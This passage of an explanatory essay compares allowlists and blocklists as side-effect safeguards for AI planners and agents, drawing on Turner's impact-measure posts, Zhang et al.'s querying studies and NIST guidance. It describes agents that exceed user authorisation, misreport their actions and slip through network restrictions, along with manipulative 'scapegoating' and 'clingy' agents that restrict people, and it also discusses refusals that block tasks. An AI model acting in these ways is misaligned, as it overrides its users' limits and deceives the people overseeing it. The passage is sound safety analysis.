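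Arbital doesn't claim this is enough. A simple, narrow category may still contain dangerous members, and a powerful search for the highest-scoring member might find them. The article suggests treating a plan as unusual if it is the only approved plan with some special property that the search was looking for. But this might flag every plan the machine chooses, since being chosen is itself a special property.

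### How finely should designers describe a change?

The entry "A plate moves from the table to the sink" permits lowering the plate gently, dropping it without cracking it, and putting it down on top of a baby's bottle. Narrower entries would help, but 30 kinds of object and 12 places already give 30 × 12 × 11 = 3,960 possible moves, without specifying speed or heat. A broader entry, such as "Crockery moves into the kitchen", replaces hundreds of these but also lets the robot leave the plates on the kitchen floor.

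The right description can also change as the machine learns. In one of Turner's examples, the list does not permit breaking up a floor into tiles. The machine then comes to represent the floor as a collection of tiles, so it no longer counts removing them as a side effect.

Even well-described changes can add up to harm. A cooking robot needs permission to move a spoonful of salt from the jar to the soup, and thirty permitted spoonfuls ruin the soup. Designers could limit the number of spoonfuls, but different permitted changes can also combine to cause harm. If the robot is allowed to put plates in the sink and turn on the tap, it can flood the kitchen by leaving a plate over the drain. The list still helps here if the world model predicts the flood, because a wet floor is not a permitted change.

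Some combinations involve a delay. A commenter on Turner's next post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), described a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which breaks it moments later. In a vase factory, putting vases on the belt may be the robot's job. Whether the entry is safe depends on where the belt goes, so the people who write the list need to know accurately what causes what in that particular place. Turner agreed that this was a lot to ask. He had intended the machine to simulate the long-run effects of each action, so its world model would need that knowledge instead. He was more worried that an intelligent machine could optimise hard through the permitted changes, or through technicalities in how it recognises objects.

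### Effects the machine doesn't track

Turner argues that gaps in an allowlist mean "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This is true only of changes that the machine tracks. He gives the example of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data but incurs no penalty because the drive is still a drive. Heat could also go unpenalised, because a room that becomes unbearably hot still contains the same objects. An allowlist, like a blocklist, permits by default any harm that the machine's representation leaves out.

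Damage that builds up gradually may also go largely unpenalised, because Turner's penalty discounts small shifts in belief that might be sensor noise.

His method assumes that the machine's classes describe the vast majority of harmful effects, at least indirectly. For example, pollution might go unpenalised at first but later damage many things that the machine tracks. This is a strong assumption, but a blocklist requires more. Designers of an allowlist need a good inventory of the things in a kitchen, and designers of a blocklist also have to imagine what could go wrong with each one.

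### Changes the robot didn't cause

To stop the robot from making the grandfather carry plates, the list has to treat his walk to the kitchen as a forbidden change. But he may be going there for a glass of water, and penalising the robot for his walk gives it a reason to keep him in his chair.

Turner calls agents that interfere in this way "clingy" and admits that his method produces them. He describes the problem as a gaping hole in impact measures generally. For example, a machine that cured people of a disease might then hold them in some kind of protected stasis, because healthy people can cause damage. A critic in the comments thought this the most damning fault, because the safeguard could make a machine dangerous even if its goals were already right.

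In his second post, Turner uses doing nothing as the baseline. The penalty covers only effects that the machine's own actions cause, and people's reactions count as their own choices. If a robot pushes a vase to one side and somebody then decides to smash it, the robot receives no penalty.

This solves the clinginess but gives the robot a reason to work through people. In a later post, Turner describes an agent that gets others to break vases on its behalf as "scapegoating". Plans E and F come close to this, because if the robot asks the grandfather to help and he agrees, his walk and any fall are attributed to him. Turner suspects that the trade-off may be fundamental. A machine has a reason to restrict people if it is held responsible for all their reactions, and a reason to manipulate them if it is held responsible for none. He could not find a way to distinguish a threat from an ordinary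 request without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Refusals and questions

An allowlist that covers nearly every harmless change can still block a large share of tasks. Suppose it includes 99% of the harmless changes that tasks require, and whether it includes one is independent of the others. A task goes ahead only if all its changes are on the list:

| Different changes the task needs | Tasks the list blocks |
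|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 200 | 87% |

An agent that is unsure what it may change can ask its user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), studied a household agent that may change only what its user has explicitly permitted. A strict constraint forbids it from changing anything it is unsure about. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and the others involve moving a box or opening a door. Without asking, the robot might have no safe route or only a slow one, but asking about every object would exhaust the user's patience.

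Their method first drops any question whose answer could never affect the best plan, such as one about a box that isn't on any useful route. It then chooses the questions that leave the smallest possible regret. Suppose the table-clearing robot can ask only one question. Using the trolley would save three minutes, and stacking the bowls would save one. The robot asks about the trolley, because it then risks missing a permitted saving of only one minute rather than three.

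Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated offices, each with ten carpets that the robot might be forbidden to dirty. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that knows of no safe plan. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

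In the 2018 paper, the robot had a complete and correct model of its world. The paper's guarantee therefore doesn't cover side effects the model leaves out. A robot in a real kitchen would also have to guess which questions matter.

### Why allowlists grow

Every refusal gives somebody a reason to add an entry. When the robot won't touch a new salad bowl, the family notices at once and asks for the list to be widened. Nobody asks for an entry to be narrowed until it has caused damage. If one approval in 100 is a mistake and the mistakes are independent, a list has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake after 200 approvals.

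People in a hurry also prefer broad entries. Adding "Anything in the kitchen may move anywhere in the kitchen" would end most of the family's complaints, but it would also remove most of the protection the list provides.

Turner wanted people to be able to extend the list after training, because a fixed list could trap them in a tolerable but second-rate future. He suggested that the machine propose the extensions itself and be indifferent to whether people accept them. But a planner is not indifferent by default, because if its world model predicts that a one-sided explanation will get a faster plan approved, giving that explanation improves its score.

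### Allowlists in computer security

Organisations already use allowlists to decide which programs may run on their computers. Ordinary antivirus software relies on a blocklist instead. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which gives the advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says an allowlist can be significantly more effective against malicious software that nobody has seen before.

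Lists of permitted programs involve the same choice between broad and narrow entries. A list that identifies programs by filename is easy to maintain but weak, because a harmful file can have the same name as a harmless one. According to the guide, combining the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, generally gives the best accuracy. But keeping such a list up to date as software changes can be a heavy burden for the organisation.

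The guide recommends testing the system in monitoring mode before relying on it, especially to see how it handles software updates. The system may be unsuitable if staff have to switch the list off to install security updates. Larger installations need trained people to maintain them. The guide also describes a "graylist" of programs that nobody has yet judged, which the system can refer to a user or an administrator. Robot designers could borrow both ideas by logging what a new list would have refused and sending doubtful cases to a person.

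According to the guide, allowlists are most practical on centrally managed computers that always do much the same work, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software. It also strongly recommends them where security matters more than unrestricted use. Published figures on how much work is lost because of them are hard to find, so the case for them rests more on expert judgement than on measurement.

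The comparison with a planner is limited because these lists control which programs start, not everything a program does afterwards. A permitted browser can still send the wrong document to the wrong person, just as a permitted robot arm can still drop a plate.

### Permission lists for AI agents

AI agents that work on computers act through tools, such as an email program or a command line. People who deploy an agent can limit its scope by telling it in its instructions what it may do, or by having separate software check each request and refuse any that is not on a list. An agent can ignore its instructions, but the software, if it works, refuses a forbidden request whatever the agent concludes about it.

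*Task Success Is Not Enough*, the test on office tasks, used sets of permitted changes to count violations. Software could have enforced those sets instead. It would probably have blocked the unauthorised changes but left some tasks unfinished. The closest measurement of that loss is the fall in success rates when three of the models had to ask for confirmation first.

Scope was also one of the reasons OpenAI gave in September 2026 for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch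 after safety tests* adds that it sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

The model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An allowlist involves the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, but here the model has to strike the balance itself. An agent trained to finish its work may treat a limit on its permissions as another obstacle to push through.

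The public evidence is thin, because the articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations and did not always describe its own actions accurately. Users therefore need a record of an agent's actions that the agent did not write, and software that checks each request can supply one.

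Enforcement by software can fail too. Earlier in September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI paused similar work with its most capable models. Software also checks only what its designers have it examine, so a list that permits an agent to forward emails won't stop it from forwarding the wrong one. For a planner like LeCun's, designers could use the list twice, once in the cost function to reject plans by their predicted effects, and once in separate software to check each action before the robot carries it out. If the second check used its own sensors and rules, it would still work when the planner's world model made a wrong prediction.

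### Narrow tasks and open-ended work

An allowlist seems the better choice when a task needs few kinds of change, the surroundings stay much the same, and a refusal does much less harm than an accident. Clearing a table nearly fits this description, and moving parts between two trays with a robot arm fits it very well. Turner's critic accepted that the method might help with housecleaning robots, but expected it to stop helping somewhere between those and a superintelligence. Turner was also sceptical that it would work in much more capable machines.

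Another commenter gave "make money" as a task for which avoiding side effects may not work. Almost everything a business does affects somebody, and whether an effect is acceptable depends on details that no short list contains. The commenter argued that a machine would need a detailed model of its user's values to make money safely, and that a machine with such a model would not need a separate safeguard. Turner replied that people might still want a safeguard because they may not know whether the machine's values are right. A blocklist lets the machine do this kind of work, but it doesn't protect people from harms that its authors overlooked.

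Designers can also use a blocklist for one part of a task and an allowlist for another. A planner that looks for new medicines could search simulated molecules with only a blocklist of known dangers, because an allowlist would limit it to molecules that someone had already approved. An allowlist could then restrict what the planner may order, publish or send to a laboratory. There are far fewer kinds of these actions than there are molecules, so a person could review each new kind before adding it to the list.
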